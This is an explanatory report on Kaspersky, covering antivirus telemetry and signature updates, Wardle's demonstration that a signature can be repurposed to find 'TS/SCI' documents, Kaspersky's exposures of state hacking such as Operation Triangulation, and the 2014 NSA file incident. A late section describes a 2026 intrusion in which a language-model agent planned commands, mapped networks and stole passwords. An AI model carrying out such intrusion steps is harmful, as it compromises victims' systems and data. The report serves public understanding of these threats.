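# Kaspersky: a foreign security company as defender and suspected intelligence channel, and what the case means for access to AI vulnerability tools

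## What a security company can see and do on its customers' computers

Kaspersky is a Moscow-based computer-security company that sells antivirus software. Its researchers are known for exposing hacking operations run by governments. The United States ordered federal agencies to remove its products in 2017 and banned sales of its security software to everyone else in the country in 2024, saying the Russian state could use that software for spying or sabotage. The company denies the ties to Russian intelligence that US officials allege. The public evidence consists of company and government documents, press reports citing unnamed officials, and inferences from Russian law and from what the software can do.

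The Kaspersky case has recently become relevant to AI developers. They now have models that can find software flaws, and often exploit them, with little human help, and they must decide which security companies may use these models. The decision is difficult for a company that protects a great many computers but is subject to Russian law. How difficult it is depends partly on what a security company can do on its customers' computers.

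### The company

Eugene Kaspersky, his then wife Natalya and a few colleagues founded the company in Moscow in 1997. Eugene had entered the technical faculty of the KGB Higher School, a training college of the Soviet security service, at 16, and graduated in 1987 with a degree in mathematical engineering. He then worked for the Soviet military as a software engineer until 1991. In 1989 a virus called Cascade infected his work computer, and he wrote a program to remove it. Fighting viruses became his hobby, and the work grew into the company's product. Natalya ran the company at first while he led its research. He has been chief executive since 2007.

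Accounts differ on whether his military service was intelligence work. In a one-page paper, *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, counts him among the former Russian intelligence officers on the company's staff, without giving details. His schooling and military service are well documented, but they date from more than thirty years ago and are weak evidence of whom he answers to now.

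Kaspersky is privately owned, and its holding company is registered in Britain. The public register there, Companies House's *KASPERSKY LABS LIMITED*, lists Eugene Kaspersky as a person with significant control. The Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), which banned US sales, calls him the majority owner. The company's sustainability report, *Scaling Security*, says only that he is the holding company's largest shareholder, and describes a board of two directors, both executives. British registration matters less than it may seem because, according to the Department of Commerce, a Russian company holds the rights to the software and much of the design and development takes place in Russia.

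Kaspersky (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $836 million at constant exchange rates, or $944.6 million at actual rates. According to its sustainability report, it had 5,691 employees at the end of that year. The company says it has nearly 200,000 organisations and 70 million individual consumers as customers. More than 120 other companies have also licensed its technology for their own products, and buyers of those products may not know they contain Kaspersky's code.

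### How a file reaches the vendor, and what comes back

Antivirus software has to inspect a file before the file can do harm, so it needs more power over the computer than almost any other program. Part of it usually runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to everything else. *DAVFI*, a project to build an open antivirus program, follows the usual steps. As *Advances in Security in Computing and Communications* (2017) describes it, kernel drivers alert the analysis service whenever someone opens a relevant file. The service first checks whether the file is already known to be harmless, then whether it matches known malware, and uses slower methods only if neither check is conclusive.

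Patrick Wardle, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency (NSA), watched Kaspersky's Mac product scan files in late 2017 and described what he saw in Objective-See's *All Your Docs Are Belong To Us*. He first saved a text file containing a harmless string that antivirus products treat as malware for test purposes. The scanner opened the file, read all 68 bytes and deleted it. When he edited an ordinary document, the scanner opened and read that too. Wardle saw nothing sinister in this, because documents can carry malicious code and a good scanner needs to check them.

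The scanner recognises known malware by its signatures, which are patterns that tell the software which files to flag. The simplest signatures are a run of bytes or a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) notes that some vendors also compute fingerprints for chunks of a file. New malware has no signature yet, so vendors add heuristics, which are rules about what suspicious programs tend to look like or do. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) lists counts of instructions, the pattern of requests a program makes to the operating system, and in some products machine learning. An antivirus engine may also run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch how it behaves.

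All of this takes time. Customers dislike slow computers, and *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) points out that vendors therefore find the more demanding techniques hard to use on the customer's machine. When the software finds something new, it sends a sample to the vendor's servers for further study. The data it sends is called telemetry and can include whole files.

Kaspersky's telemetry system is the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN). According to a Kaspersky white paper, it takes data from a customer's device only after the customer accepts an agreement. An automated system rates the object in question. If the rating is unclear, human analysts examine the object and add their verdict to the network so that other customers' machines can block the same object. Kaspersky's *Protection From a Cloud* promises that all connected computers will receive information about a threat within a minute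 of its first detection.

The same page says that KSN collects only information about files, never the files themselves. Other company documents contradict this. Kaspersky's *A Global Threat Intelligence Exchange Network Based on Data Science* refers to customers sharing suspicious and previously unknown malicious files, along with data about them, and the KSN terms quoted by Objective-See allow the service to submit whole files for examination. The safest assumption is that whole files sometimes leave the customer's computer.

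Kaspersky and the Department of Commerce disagree about what else leaves the computer. The department says KSN could help Russia gather data including internet addresses, physical location, installed software, downloads, certain websites visited and account names. Kaspersky says it uses KSN data as aggregated statistics and does not attribute it to specific people. The department answered that the company's licence agreement mentions unique device identifiers, registration details and location, which together could well identify someone. Telemetry of this kind is normal in the industry, though. Trend Micro, an American-Japanese competitor, says its feedback service receives data such as file checksums, file names and paths, and websites accessed.

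Vendors also send new signatures to customers' computers, often daily, and the software installs them automatically. The signatures can be encrypted, and a vendor can send a particular one to a single region or client. Wardle found that Kaspersky's signatures may contain executable code as well as patterns, and that the scanner links this code into itself while running. So the vendor can change what the product does on a customer's computer from one day to the next. The Department of Commerce warned that someone in control of the updates could install a malicious tool, or withhold a protective signature from chosen customers and leave them open to an attack that everyone else's software would stop. Withholding a signature would be very hard to notice, because the victim would see nothing happen.

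Customers can switch KSN off, but according to a Kaspersky datasheet, they then learn of new malware only with the next update. The company also sells a private version to organisations that cannot send data outside their own networks. These options limit routine collection if the vendor honours them, but they offer weaker protection if it does not, because the off switch is part of the vendor's software. The Department of Commerce argued that Kaspersky could modify that software to redirect data.

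### One document, two purposes

Wardle wanted to know whether someone could use this system to find secret documents without altering the antivirus program itself. He started from an existing Kaspersky signature for documents that exploit an old flaw in Microsoft Office. The signature required a file to begin with the marker of the RTF document format, be at least 23,808 bytes long, and contain several short pieces of text typical of the attack. The scanner flagged a document as malicious if it met all these conditions.

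He then overwrote search text in the scanner's memory, in one place replacing "ments}" with "TS/SCI", the label that US agencies put on top-secret documents containing especially restricted intelligence. To make a test file, he typed "TS/SCI" into the text of *Winnie the Pooh*. When he saved the file, Kaspersky's software flagged and quarantined it. Changing a few more bytes removed the size limit and let the signature match the label anywhere in a document.

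A vendor looking for secrets would not need such tampering. It could write the signature itself and send it to a chosen customer in the next update. The scanner would find the document just as it finds a virus, and KSN could send the vendor a copy as a suspicious sample.

Wardle did not test that last step. He had cut the machine's network connection so that nothing could reach Kaspersky, and he did not analyse the upload software. The evidence that a flagged file could be uploaded is the company's own description of its service, which is decent support, and Wardle's confidence that any product with an upload function could do it. He also made his changes by hand, with full control of his own computer, and warned readers not to conclude that Kaspersky or any other vendor had ever done such a thing. The experiment shows what the software could be used to do, a capability that other antivirus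 products share.

Secret files can also reach a vendor without anyone intending harm. A spy agency's hacking tool is malware, so good antivirus software should catch it. Eugene Kaspersky told the Associated Press, in *Kaspersky* (2017), that in 2014 his software had automatically taken surveillance tools marked as classified from a computer in the United States. The files came from an NSA worker.

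### Willing, compelled or penetrated

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised customers in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, to replace Kaspersky's antivirus products. CyberScoop reported at the time that the agency did not accuse Kaspersky of any specific violation. The BSI distinguished three ways a vendor can come to serve an intelligence service. The vendor may help by choice (*willing*), act under legal or other pressure (*compelled*), or help unknowingly because hackers or infiltrators have got inside (*penetrated*). Wardle had drawn much the same distinction in 2017 in remarks to the *New York Times*, repeated in Security Affairs' *Former NSA hacker reversed Kaspersky Lab antivirus to compose signatures*.

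Evidence that a vendor was willing would include contracts, payments, or internal messages in which managers agree to look for an intelligence service's targets. ODNI asserts something close to this, that former intelligence officers at Kaspersky use their positions to pass identifying client data to serving officers. Its paper gives no names, dates or documents in support. Even if the assertion is true, it doesn't establish whether the employees had the chief executive's approval, which would make the company willing, or acted without his knowledge, which would mean it had been penetrated.

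If the Russian government compelled Kaspersky to help it, the evidence would be an order, a witness who received one, or perhaps hardware. Russian law obliges companies to assist the FSB, the country's main domestic security agency, and Kaspersky did not dispute that duty in its dealings with the Department of Commerce. The department also cites a legal expert, Peter Maggs, who thought that companies such as Kaspersky might have to install equipment supplied by the FSB. This shows that the FSB can legally require Kaspersky's help, but not whether it has ever used that power to reach the company's foreign customers. An order to do so would presumably be secret.

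Breaking into the vendor's network is the route most likely to leave technical traces, such as an intruder's tools or a log of searches that no analyst ran. The vendor is best placed to find these traces, and has an obvious interest in what the public is told about them. Kaspersky has argued that outsiders would find it difficult to secretly subvert its process for creating signatures. Wardle replied that a malicious insider at any antivirus company who deployed a signature against a few selected targets would probably go undetected.

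The routes are nearly impossible for the customer to tell apart. An encrypted signature arrives through the usual channel, the scanner flags a file, and a copy goes to the usual servers, just as in an honest search for malware. The differences are who asked for the signature and who reads the file afterwards, and the customer can see neither. A spy who only reads the vendor's collection of samples need not change anything on the customer's machine. The security writer Bruce Schneier raised this possibility in *Yet Another Russian Hack of the NSA* in October 2017, suggesting that Russian spies might have subverted a perfectly reasonable security feature.

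If an investigator did recover a signature that matched "TS/SCI" and nothing malicious, and that had gone only to one ministry's computers, it would be strong evidence of espionage. It still would not show whether the signature came from a manager, an FSB order or an intruder. Real finds could easily be more ambiguous, because a code word inside a hacking tool may also appear in the tool's manual, and a signature written to detect the tool would then match the manual too. Inspecting the product's source code would not resolve these questions, because signatures are separate from that code and change far more often.

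A customer's document is just as lost whether hackers broke into the vendor, the FSB ordered it to hand the document over, or its management cooperated willingly, but the remedy depends on which of these happened. Better defences at the vendor help against hackers but not against an FSB order. Moving staff and servers out of Russia might weaken the order's force, but it would not stop a management that wanted to cooperate.

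The Department of Commerce did not have to choose between these explanations, because its test was whether Russia could use the software strategically to harm the United States. Most antivirus vendors would fail that kind of test if it considered only what their software can do. A 2017 US intelligence memo, which a reader transcribed beneath Schneier's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (2024), acknowledges that all antivirus software has "persistent, invasive access" to customers' data. Both the memo and the department's decision distinguished Kaspersky from other vendors because the Russian government could give it orders.

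## What Kaspersky's researchers found and whom they exposed, 2010 to 2026

Kaspersky's researchers have uncovered several government hacking tools, some of them through the same telemetry that worries the company's critics. Much of this work comes from its Global Research and Analysis Team (GReAT), formed in 2008. Kaspersky says the team has more than 35 experts in Europe, Russia, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. Outsiders can check many of the team's most important findings. For example, Apple or Google can check whether a reported flaw in an iPhone or a web browser is real and needs fixing.

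### From Stuxnet to the Equation Group

Sergey Ulasen found Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked nearly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges, in 2010 while working for a small Belarusian antivirus company. He joined Kaspersky afterwards. Kaspersky contributed to the analysis of the worm, and its researchers were among those who told Microsoft about a flaw in the Windows print service that the worm used to spread. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning it was unknown to the software's maker and so had no fix. Competitors did at least as much, and Symantec published the fullest early account of the code.

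Kaspersky has a better claim to having discovered Flame. In 2012 the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, asked the company to investigate a virus that was erasing data at Iran's oil ministry. Brookings' *Russia’s Top Cyber Sleuth Foils US Spies, Helps Kremlin Pals*, a 2012 profile of Eugene Kaspersky, describes how analysts searched archived reports from customers' machines until one file name, ~DEB93D.tmp, stood out. They eventually found the malware behind it on 417 customers' computers, 185 of them in Iran. Some had been infected since 2010, but no one at Kaspersky had looked closely at the malware.

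Flame had about 20 modules. One switched on the computer's microphone, and another collected files, especially design drawings. Kaspersky announced the find on 28 May 2012. It said professionals had written the code, almost certainly for a government, but did not say which one. A university laboratory in Budapest confirmed the find with its own analysis the same day, and within a week Microsoft revoked certificates that Flame's developers had abused to pass off their code as Microsoft's. Three weeks after the announcement, the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame.

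The Flame investigation also illustrates the problem with Kaspersky. An outside body asked for help, and staff in Moscow searched data from customers' computers in another country for a particular file. Defenders ought to do this, but it is technically close to the search that US officials fear the FSB could order.

In January 2013 Kaspersky described Red October, an espionage campaign that had been stealing files from embassies, governments and research institutes for about five years. Many of the victims were in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and a good number were in Russia. The researchers concluded from traces in the code that the operators spoke Russian and had borrowed some of their exploits from Chinese hackers, but they did not claim that a government was behind the campaign. Many Russian speakers don't work for the Russian state, so Red October on its own is weak evidence that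 Kaspersky was willing to expose Russian government spies.

The Equation Group report of February 2015 was more damaging to the United States. Kaspersky called this group the most advanced it had seen. Its tools could rewrite hard drive firmware, the built-in software that runs the drive, so an infection survived even if the owner wiped the disk and reinstalled everything. The group had also used two of Stuxnet's zero-days before Stuxnet did, which suggested it had worked with Stuxnet's developers. Kaspersky did not name the NSA, but an unnamed former NSA employee told Reuters that the analysis was correct. The classified files that Kaspersky's software had taken from an NSA worker's computer in 2014 included some of the group's tools.

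### How the iPhone attack worked

In early 2023 Kaspersky's network monitoring picked up unusual traffic from iPhones on the office Wi-Fi at its Moscow headquarters. Each phone contacted Apple's iMessage servers, downloaded a few kilobytes and then connected for less than a minute to a server called backuprabbit.com. It then connected for longer to another unfamiliar server. The activity stopped when the phone restarted. Kaspersky's researchers assumed the attackers could listen through the phones' microphones and read staff messages, so they met in person to discuss the case and sometimes put their phones in bags that block radio signals.

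Forensic tools at the time could not copy the contents of recent iPhones, so the team worked from ordinary backups. It found no malware in them, but the phones' data-usage records showed traffic from BackupAgent, a process that had been obsolete for years and should not have been running.

The attackers' code was harder to get. The team routed traffic from previously infected phones through its own server and waited for another attack. The attackers encrypted their communications with keys generated on the phone, so the researchers altered the malicious code on its way to the phone to make it use a key they knew. The original iMessage attachment deleted itself after use, so the researchers corrupted a few bytes of it during download. The phone then failed to open the attachment, so the exploit never ran and the decryption key stayed in the message database, where the team could recover it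 from a backup.

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), all of Kaspersky, presented the whole attack chain, which they named Operation Triangulation, at a conference in Hamburg that December. The attack began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing the owner anything. The attachment exploited a flaw in an obscure, Apple-only font instruction that had existed since the early 1990s. This let the attackers run their own code, including about 11,000 lines of JavaScript. A second zero-day, an arithmetic error in the kernel, then let them read and change the phone's entire physical memory.

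Recent iPhones also have hardware that protects the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory, even from someone who can write to the rest. The attackers bypassed it with an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. They sent data, its destination and a short check value to a set of registers, which are small storage locations that control parts of a chip. The chip then wrote the data to that destination.

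Larin searched Apple's device files, published source code and firmware for references to these registers and found none. Their addresses lay close to those of the graphics coprocessor, and when he tried to access them, the coprocessor crashed, which confirmed the connection. He guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the feature for testing, or that someone had left it in by mistake. How the attackers learned to use it remains unknown. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin worked out that the check value was an error-correcting code, which gives a clue to the feature's original purpose.

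By this stage the attackers controlled the phone and could have installed spyware straight away, but their code first deleted its traces and opened an invisible Safari window on a web page that checked whether the phone belonged to an intended victim. If it did, the page used a fourth zero-day to attack Safari, and a different program exploited the kernel and hardware flaws again. The attackers then loaded the spyware, which could send them microphone recordings, photos from messaging apps and the phone's location. The oldest traces that Kaspersky (2023) found were from 2019.

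Apple fixed the kernel flaw on 21 June 2023. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 16.5.1 and iPadOS 16.5.1* (2023) credits four Kaspersky researchers by name, and Security Affairs' *Apple addressed actively exploited zero-day flaws in iOS, macOS, and Safari* reports that three of them also found the Safari flaw. An earlier patch had already removed the font instruction. Apple could not change the chips in phones it had already sold, so in iOS 16.6 it added the hardware feature's addresses to a list of protected ranges that the operating system checks before allowing access. The US government added this hardware flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and the entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2023-38606*, set a deadline of 16 August 2023 for fixing it. Kaspersky's research therefore made federal systems safer, even though they could no longer run its products.

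### The FSB's accusation against Apple

Kaspersky first disclosed the attack on 1 June 2023. The same day, the FSB said that US intelligence had hacked several thousand iPhones, including some with SIM cards registered with foreign embassies in Russia, and that Apple was cooperating with the NSA. Apple denied ever working with any government to put a backdoor in its products, and the NSA declined to comment. Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones* (2023) pointed out that the FSB published none of the technical details that Western governments commonly release with such accusations.

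A Kaspersky spokeswoman first said the company could not verify that the two attacks were connected. An hour later, according to The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices to spy on diplomats* (2023), she added that Russia's computer-security agency had publicly said the technical indicators were the same. Ivan Kwiatkowski, a senior Kaspersky researcher, then wrote that the two sets of activity were related.

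The two announcements are unlikely to have come on the same day by chance. Kaspersky had probably shared its findings with Russian authorities beforehand, or the FSB at least knew when the company would publish. Such contact would be a real tie to the state, but a fairly ordinary one, since Western security companies also brief their governments about espionage they discover. Sharing indicators of an attack on one's own staff is also very different from handing over customers' files. The FSB may also have investigated on its own. Russian media had reported in March that the president's administration was telling employees to get rid of their iPhones. Kaspersky had noticed the attack by then, so the warning could have started with the company, but the Kremlin could easily have distrusted American phones without it.

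No public evidence supports the accusation against Apple, although the attackers' knowledge of an undocumented chip feature raises the question of who told them. They could have learned of it from a leak, a former employee or long experimentation, and Larin and colleagues thought an old software release might have revealed it by mistake. The researchers named no attacker. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes in *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* that Russian security services attribute the operation to the NSA. The number of victims is also uncertain, because the figure of several thousand comes from one of those services, the FSB, while Kaspersky confirmed several dozen infected phones among its own staff.

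### A Chrome flaw and an Italian spyware maker

In March 2025 Kaspersky's software detected another zero-day in use, this time against Google's Chrome browser. The attackers emailed Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies invitations to the Primakov Readings, a Russian foreign-policy forum, and clicking the link was enough to infect the computer. Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* (2025) attributes the attack to an unnamed state-sponsored group. Google released a fix on 25 March and, by Kaspersky's account, thanked the company for the discovery.

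The flaw was in how Chrome passed on references to things in Windows. Chrome runs web pages in a sandbox that limits their access to the rest of the computer. When a sandboxed page needs to pass on such a reference, a more trusted part of the browser copies it. Windows uses a few special numbers as shorthand, and -2 means "the current thread" (a thread is a running strand of a program). When the attackers' code passed on -2, the trusted part of Chrome treated this as its *own* thread and sent back a working reference to it, which let the attackers run code outside the sandbox. Chrome already checked for -1, but its developers had overlooked -2. Firefox's developers then found a similar mistake in their browser and fixed it.

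Kaspersky never obtained the other exploit in the chain, which first let the attackers run code inside the browser. Catching it would have meant waiting for another wave of attacks and leaving users exposed.

Seven months later Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* traced the group's activity back to 2022, with further victims in Russia and Belarus. In some of those attacks the group had used Dante, a commercial spyware product from Memento Labs in Milan, the successor to the notorious Hacking Team. The researchers found the name "Dante" in the code, along with a version number that matched a talk Memento had given to police and intelligence agencies in 2023. The code also resembled Hacking Team's older spyware. Memento's chief executive, Paolo Lezzi, later confirmed to TechCrunch that the spyware was his company's. Kaspersky inferred from shared code that the same toolset was behind the Chrome attack,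 though it did not see Dante there. It has not said which government, if any, was the customer. The attackers wrote good Russian, but mistakes in other emails suggested that they were not native speakers.

### Does Kaspersky spare Russia?

The Brookings profile made the charge of selective exposure in its title and portrayed Eugene Kaspersky as busy revealing other countries' secrets. It reported that his researchers trained FSB agents in digital forensics and helped them with criminal cases. An unnamed figure in Russia's technology industry claimed that a "substantial part" of the company was closely involved with the FSB. Eugene Kaspersky said the agency had never asked him to tamper with his software.

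The charge fits the decade after 2012 badly, though it was plausible in 2012, when the famous cases were Stuxnet and Flame. In 2014 Kaspersky published a long investigation of Turla, a Russian-speaking group that had broken into embassies, ministries and military organisations in more than 45 countries, and a year later it explained how Turla hid its servers behind hijacked satellite connections. It wrote about Sofacy, better known as Fancy Bear, in 2015 and again in 2018. In January 2021 its researchers pointed out similarities between the backdoor in the SolarWinds hack, which had hit several US government departments, and an older tool that others had tentatively linked to Turla.

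The US government says Sofacy belongs to Russian military intelligence and Turla to the FSB. If that is right, Kaspersky published research on FSB hackers both before and after American officials accused it of helping the FSB.

Kaspersky describes such groups as "Russian-speaking" and does not say who employs them, which is convenient for a company based in Moscow. But it has been just as reticent about operations that probably came from the West. Its Equation report did not name the NSA, and it did not name any government over Triangulation or ForumTroll.

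Kaspersky could also be biased earlier, in choosing what to investigate. This is harder to judge, because an antivirus company mostly finds the attacks that reach its customers. Russian intelligence concentrates on Ukraine and NATO governments, few of which still run Kaspersky's software. Western intelligence is interested in Russia, where Kaspersky is a leading supplier. So even if Kaspersky were neutral, it would now find more operations that target Russia than operations that Russia carries out.

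Kaspersky's output since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine seems to lean that way, though not entirely. In April 2023 the company described Tomiris, a Russian-speaking group that spied on governments in Central Asia and had used some of Turla's malware. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q4 2025* (2026), from the company's industrial-security team, has a section on Russian-speaking activity that begins with Sandworm, a group the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. But a section in a quarterly survey is weaker evidence than an original investigation. The next edition, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q1 2026* (2026), opens with attacks on targets in Russia.

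In July 2026 GReAT reported an espionage campaign against organisations in Central Asia and Syria, according to *Обнаружена сложная кампания кибершпионажа, ориентированная на организации Центральной Азии и Сирии* (2026), published by the Russian technology outlet CNews. In November Kaspersky's industrial team helped a Russian software developer stop a group called BO Team, which had taken over its mail servers and backup systems, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» раскрыла многомесячную кибератаку на разработчика ПО в России* (2026).

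These examples are too few to measure a bias. A fair count would sort all of Kaspersky's original investigations by suspected attacker and compare them with what competitors found in the same countries. It would also need to allow for competitors' bias toward their own countries, since American companies seem to publish much less about American spying than about Russian or Chinese spying.

Even a balanced record would not settle whether Russian intelligence has used Kaspersky's software. An honest company and one working for Moscow would both have exposed Flame and the Equation Group, so those reports are not evidence either way. The Turla research is better evidence of independence, because a company under FSB control would have had a reason to suppress it, but it is not conclusive. The FSB might tolerate reports on tools that other companies were already tracking, and good research brings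 in customers and their suspicious files. The researchers could also be sincere while a colleague or an intruder misused the telemetry.

It would be more telling if Kaspersky had recognised a Russian state tool on customers' machines and deliberately let it through. Outsiders can partly test for this by checking whether the product detects known Russian malware, but they cannot test it with malware that only Kaspersky has seen.

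### An AI-automated attack in 2026

On 2 November 2026 Kaspersky published an analysis of attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Kaspersky called it the first detailed technical account of a real AI-automated attack on organisations, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026). The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source framework intended for testing network defences. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that a language model on the attackers' server planned each step and wrote the commands. The program on the victim's computer contained no AI and only carried out those commands.

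The attackers worked by hand at first. They got in through a compromised database server, looked around for about a day and then went quiet for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it took two minutes to secure its foothold and survey the machine, and about five hours to map the network. A few days later it moved to other computers, stole passwords from several of them and exported a database, all in less than an hour. The attackers controlled administrator accounts for the whole network within three to four days of installing the agent.

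Kaspersky concluded that the attack's operator probably spoke Chinese, citing Chinese comments in the scripts, the use of a Chinese web service, and server restarts that mostly fell in business hours. It did not link the attack to a known group.

Whether this was the first such analysis depends on how much detail one requires. Four days earlier CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) had described a larger operation, in which a group linked to China used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The security company TrendAI had already analysed CyberStrikeAI's use against targets in Japan in October, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In December Microsoft connected the framework to a break-in at an internet provider. The Hacker News'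 *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attackers planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes.

Defenders would therefore have learned about AI-automated attacks, and about this tool, without Kaspersky. But they might not have learned about the attacks on the schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Kaspersky still has many customers in those regions and may well see attacks there that its American competitors miss.

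## The 2014 and 2015 intrusions and the competing accounts of them

The most serious public allegation against Kaspersky is that Russian intelligence used its antivirus software to find and steal secrets from an NSA worker's home computer. The events date from 2014 and 2015, but newspapers first reported them in October 2017, relying almost entirely on unnamed officials. Some of the evidence reportedly came from other spies, who had broken into Kaspersky's network and were watching it.

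### Duqu 2.0

In early 2015 Kaspersky was testing a prototype product on its own corporate network, designed to detect advanced attacks, when an engineer noticed unusual activity. Intruders had been in the network for months. Kaspersky Lab's *Duqu is back* (2015) disclosed the break-in that June. The company said it had waited for Microsoft to fix one of the Windows flaws the attackers had used.

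According to Security Affairs' *Duqu 2.0 the most sophisticated threat ever seen targeted also Kaspersky*, the attack probably began with a phishing email to an employee in one of the company's smaller Asia-Pacific offices. The attackers used a zero-day in the Windows kernel, which Microsoft patched on 9 June 2015, and possibly two other zero-days. The Intercept's *How Russian Firm Might Have Siphoned Tools From the NSA* (2017) dates the first infection to before 18 November 2014, when Microsoft patched another flaw that the attackers had exploited.

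Kaspersky said the attackers mainly wanted to spy on its technologies, current research and internal processes, and that its customers were safe. The attackers seemed especially interested in its work on the Equation Group and on Regin, a hacking tool that researchers have linked to Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Kaspersky had published neither investigation when the break-in began. The *New York Times* later reported that the intruders had stolen passwords, taken screenshots and copied emails and documents, so they could probably see much of what Kaspersky's analysts saw.

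Kaspersky did not name a culprit, but Israel was very probably responsible. The malware shared code and an algorithm with Duqu, a 2011 spying tool that researchers had attributed to the states behind Stuxnet. The same attackers had also hit hotels and conference venues that hosted talks on Iran's nuclear programme, from which Israel was excluded, and had launched a similar attack connected with the 70th anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz. Several targets were in the United States, which made a joint American-Israeli operation less likely. In July 2017, Eugene Kaspersky told the newspaper Calcalist that the hackers had "offices North of Tel-Aviv", according to *Israel Exposed Russian Hack into U.S. Intelligence, the New York Times Reports* (Kahan, 2017). This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits what US officials later told reporters.

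Duqu 2.0 makes it much easier to believe that Russian spies also penetrated Kaspersky, though it does not show that they did. Kaspersky said in 2017 that it had found no other intrusion in its networks, but this assurance is weaker because the company took months to notice Duqu 2.0.

### Four newspaper reports in one week

The *Wall Street Journal* published the first report on 5 October 2017. In *Russian Hackers Stole NSA Data on U.S. Cyber Defense*, Lubold and Harris (2017) wrote that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen details of how the United States breaks into foreign networks and defends its own. An NSA contractor had taken the files home and put them on his computer, and the hackers appeared to have targeted him after identifying the files through his use of Kaspersky's software. Lubold and Harris cited "multiple people with knowledge of the matter". Other passages,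 quoted in emptywheel's *Kaspersky and the Third Major Breach of NSA's Hacking Tools* (2017), date the theft to 2015 and its discovery to the spring of 2016.

This report did not say whether the hackers had learned about the files with Kaspersky's help, by hacking Kaspersky, or through a flaw in the software on the contractor's computer. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, objected at the time that there was no direct evidence that Kaspersky had told Russian intelligence anything.

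Five days later the *New York Times* reported how the Americans had found out, in an article that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017). According to the article, Israeli intelligence officers inside Kaspersky's network had watched in real time as Russian government hackers used the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The Israelis then gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation. The newspaper did not name its sources, who were current and former officials and other people briefed on the matter. The NSA, the White House and the Israeli embassy declined to comment. The article also said that the Israeli intelligence was a large part of the reason for the September 2017 order removing Kaspersky from federal agencies.

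The *Times* said it was unclear whether Eugene Kaspersky or his employees had been complicit. Russian hackers could in theory have exploited the software without the company's help, or Russian officers could have infiltrated the company without its executives knowing.

The *Washington Post* published its own account the same day, which also appeared in the *Los Angeles Times* as *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017). It described a different discovery, in which the Israelis found NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network in 2015. The NSA then investigated and concluded that the Russian government had the tools. It traced them to an employee of Tailored Access Operations, its elite hacking division, who used Kaspersky's antivirus at home. The *Post* attributed this account to people familiar with the matter and said it was not publicly known how the Russians had obtained the tools.

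The *Post* also disclosed a classified report by the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community. The council had concluded in September 2017 that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code. This was a judgement about what the FSB had probably achieved, not only about Russian law. But only the conclusion is public, and the access could have come through an order, a hack, an informant or a friendly arrangement with management.

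The *Wall Street Journal* made the strongest accusation on 11 October. Harris and Lubold (2017), in *Russia Has Turned Kaspersky Software Into Tool for Spying*, reported that the Russian government had modified the software to look for terms as broad as "top secret", as well as classified code names. Current and former officials told them that no one could have made the change without the company's knowledge. One former official called Kaspersky a "witting partner".

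In less than a week, the public allegation had changed from Russian hackers exploiting Kaspersky's product to Kaspersky helping them. The evidence that the company had helped was weak. The former official reasoned that somebody must have programmed the software to look for particular keywords and that employees "likely would have known". That is an inference about how the company works, and a malicious insider with the right to issue signatures could also have done the programming. The *Times* had described the same Israeli material a day earlier and left open whether Kaspersky had helped.

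The reports also disagree on basic facts. The first describes a contractor, while the later ones describe an employee. The *Journal* says the NSA did not connect the theft to this person's computer until 2016, while the *Post* describes a hunt that began after Israel's warning in 2015. More importantly, as The Intercept pointed out, none of the stories explains how the Israelis knew that the people running the searches were Russian government hackers and not Kaspersky employees. The *Times* says the hackers were sending what they found back to Russian intelligence systems. The screenshots are strong evidence if they show this, but not if they show only the searches. The four reports may well rest on the same few officials and the same Israeli material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

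### Kaspersky's account

Kaspersky Lab published its own version of events in *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident* on 25 October 2017. A longer technical account, *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*, followed in November.

The investigators guessed that the stolen files were related to the Equation Group, which the company had been studying at the time. They searched their archive of alerts from June 2014 onwards. Many of the alerts came from silent signatures, which report a match to the vendor without notifying the customer and can also fetch the file. Antivirus companies use them to test new signatures and to look for related malware. Some of Kaspersky's were very poor at first, and one matched almost 1.5 million times in September 2014. The investigators therefore started with the signatures that had matched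 least often and worked through the list.

They eventually found a computer where Equation signatures had matched many times in a short period. Its internet address appeared to belong to Verizon customers in the Baltimore area. The computer ran one of Kaspersky's home products, with KSN and the automatic submission of unknown malware both switched on. Between 11 September and 17 November 2014, the software detected 37 different files, and their locations suggested that a developer of the malware had plugged in removable drives.

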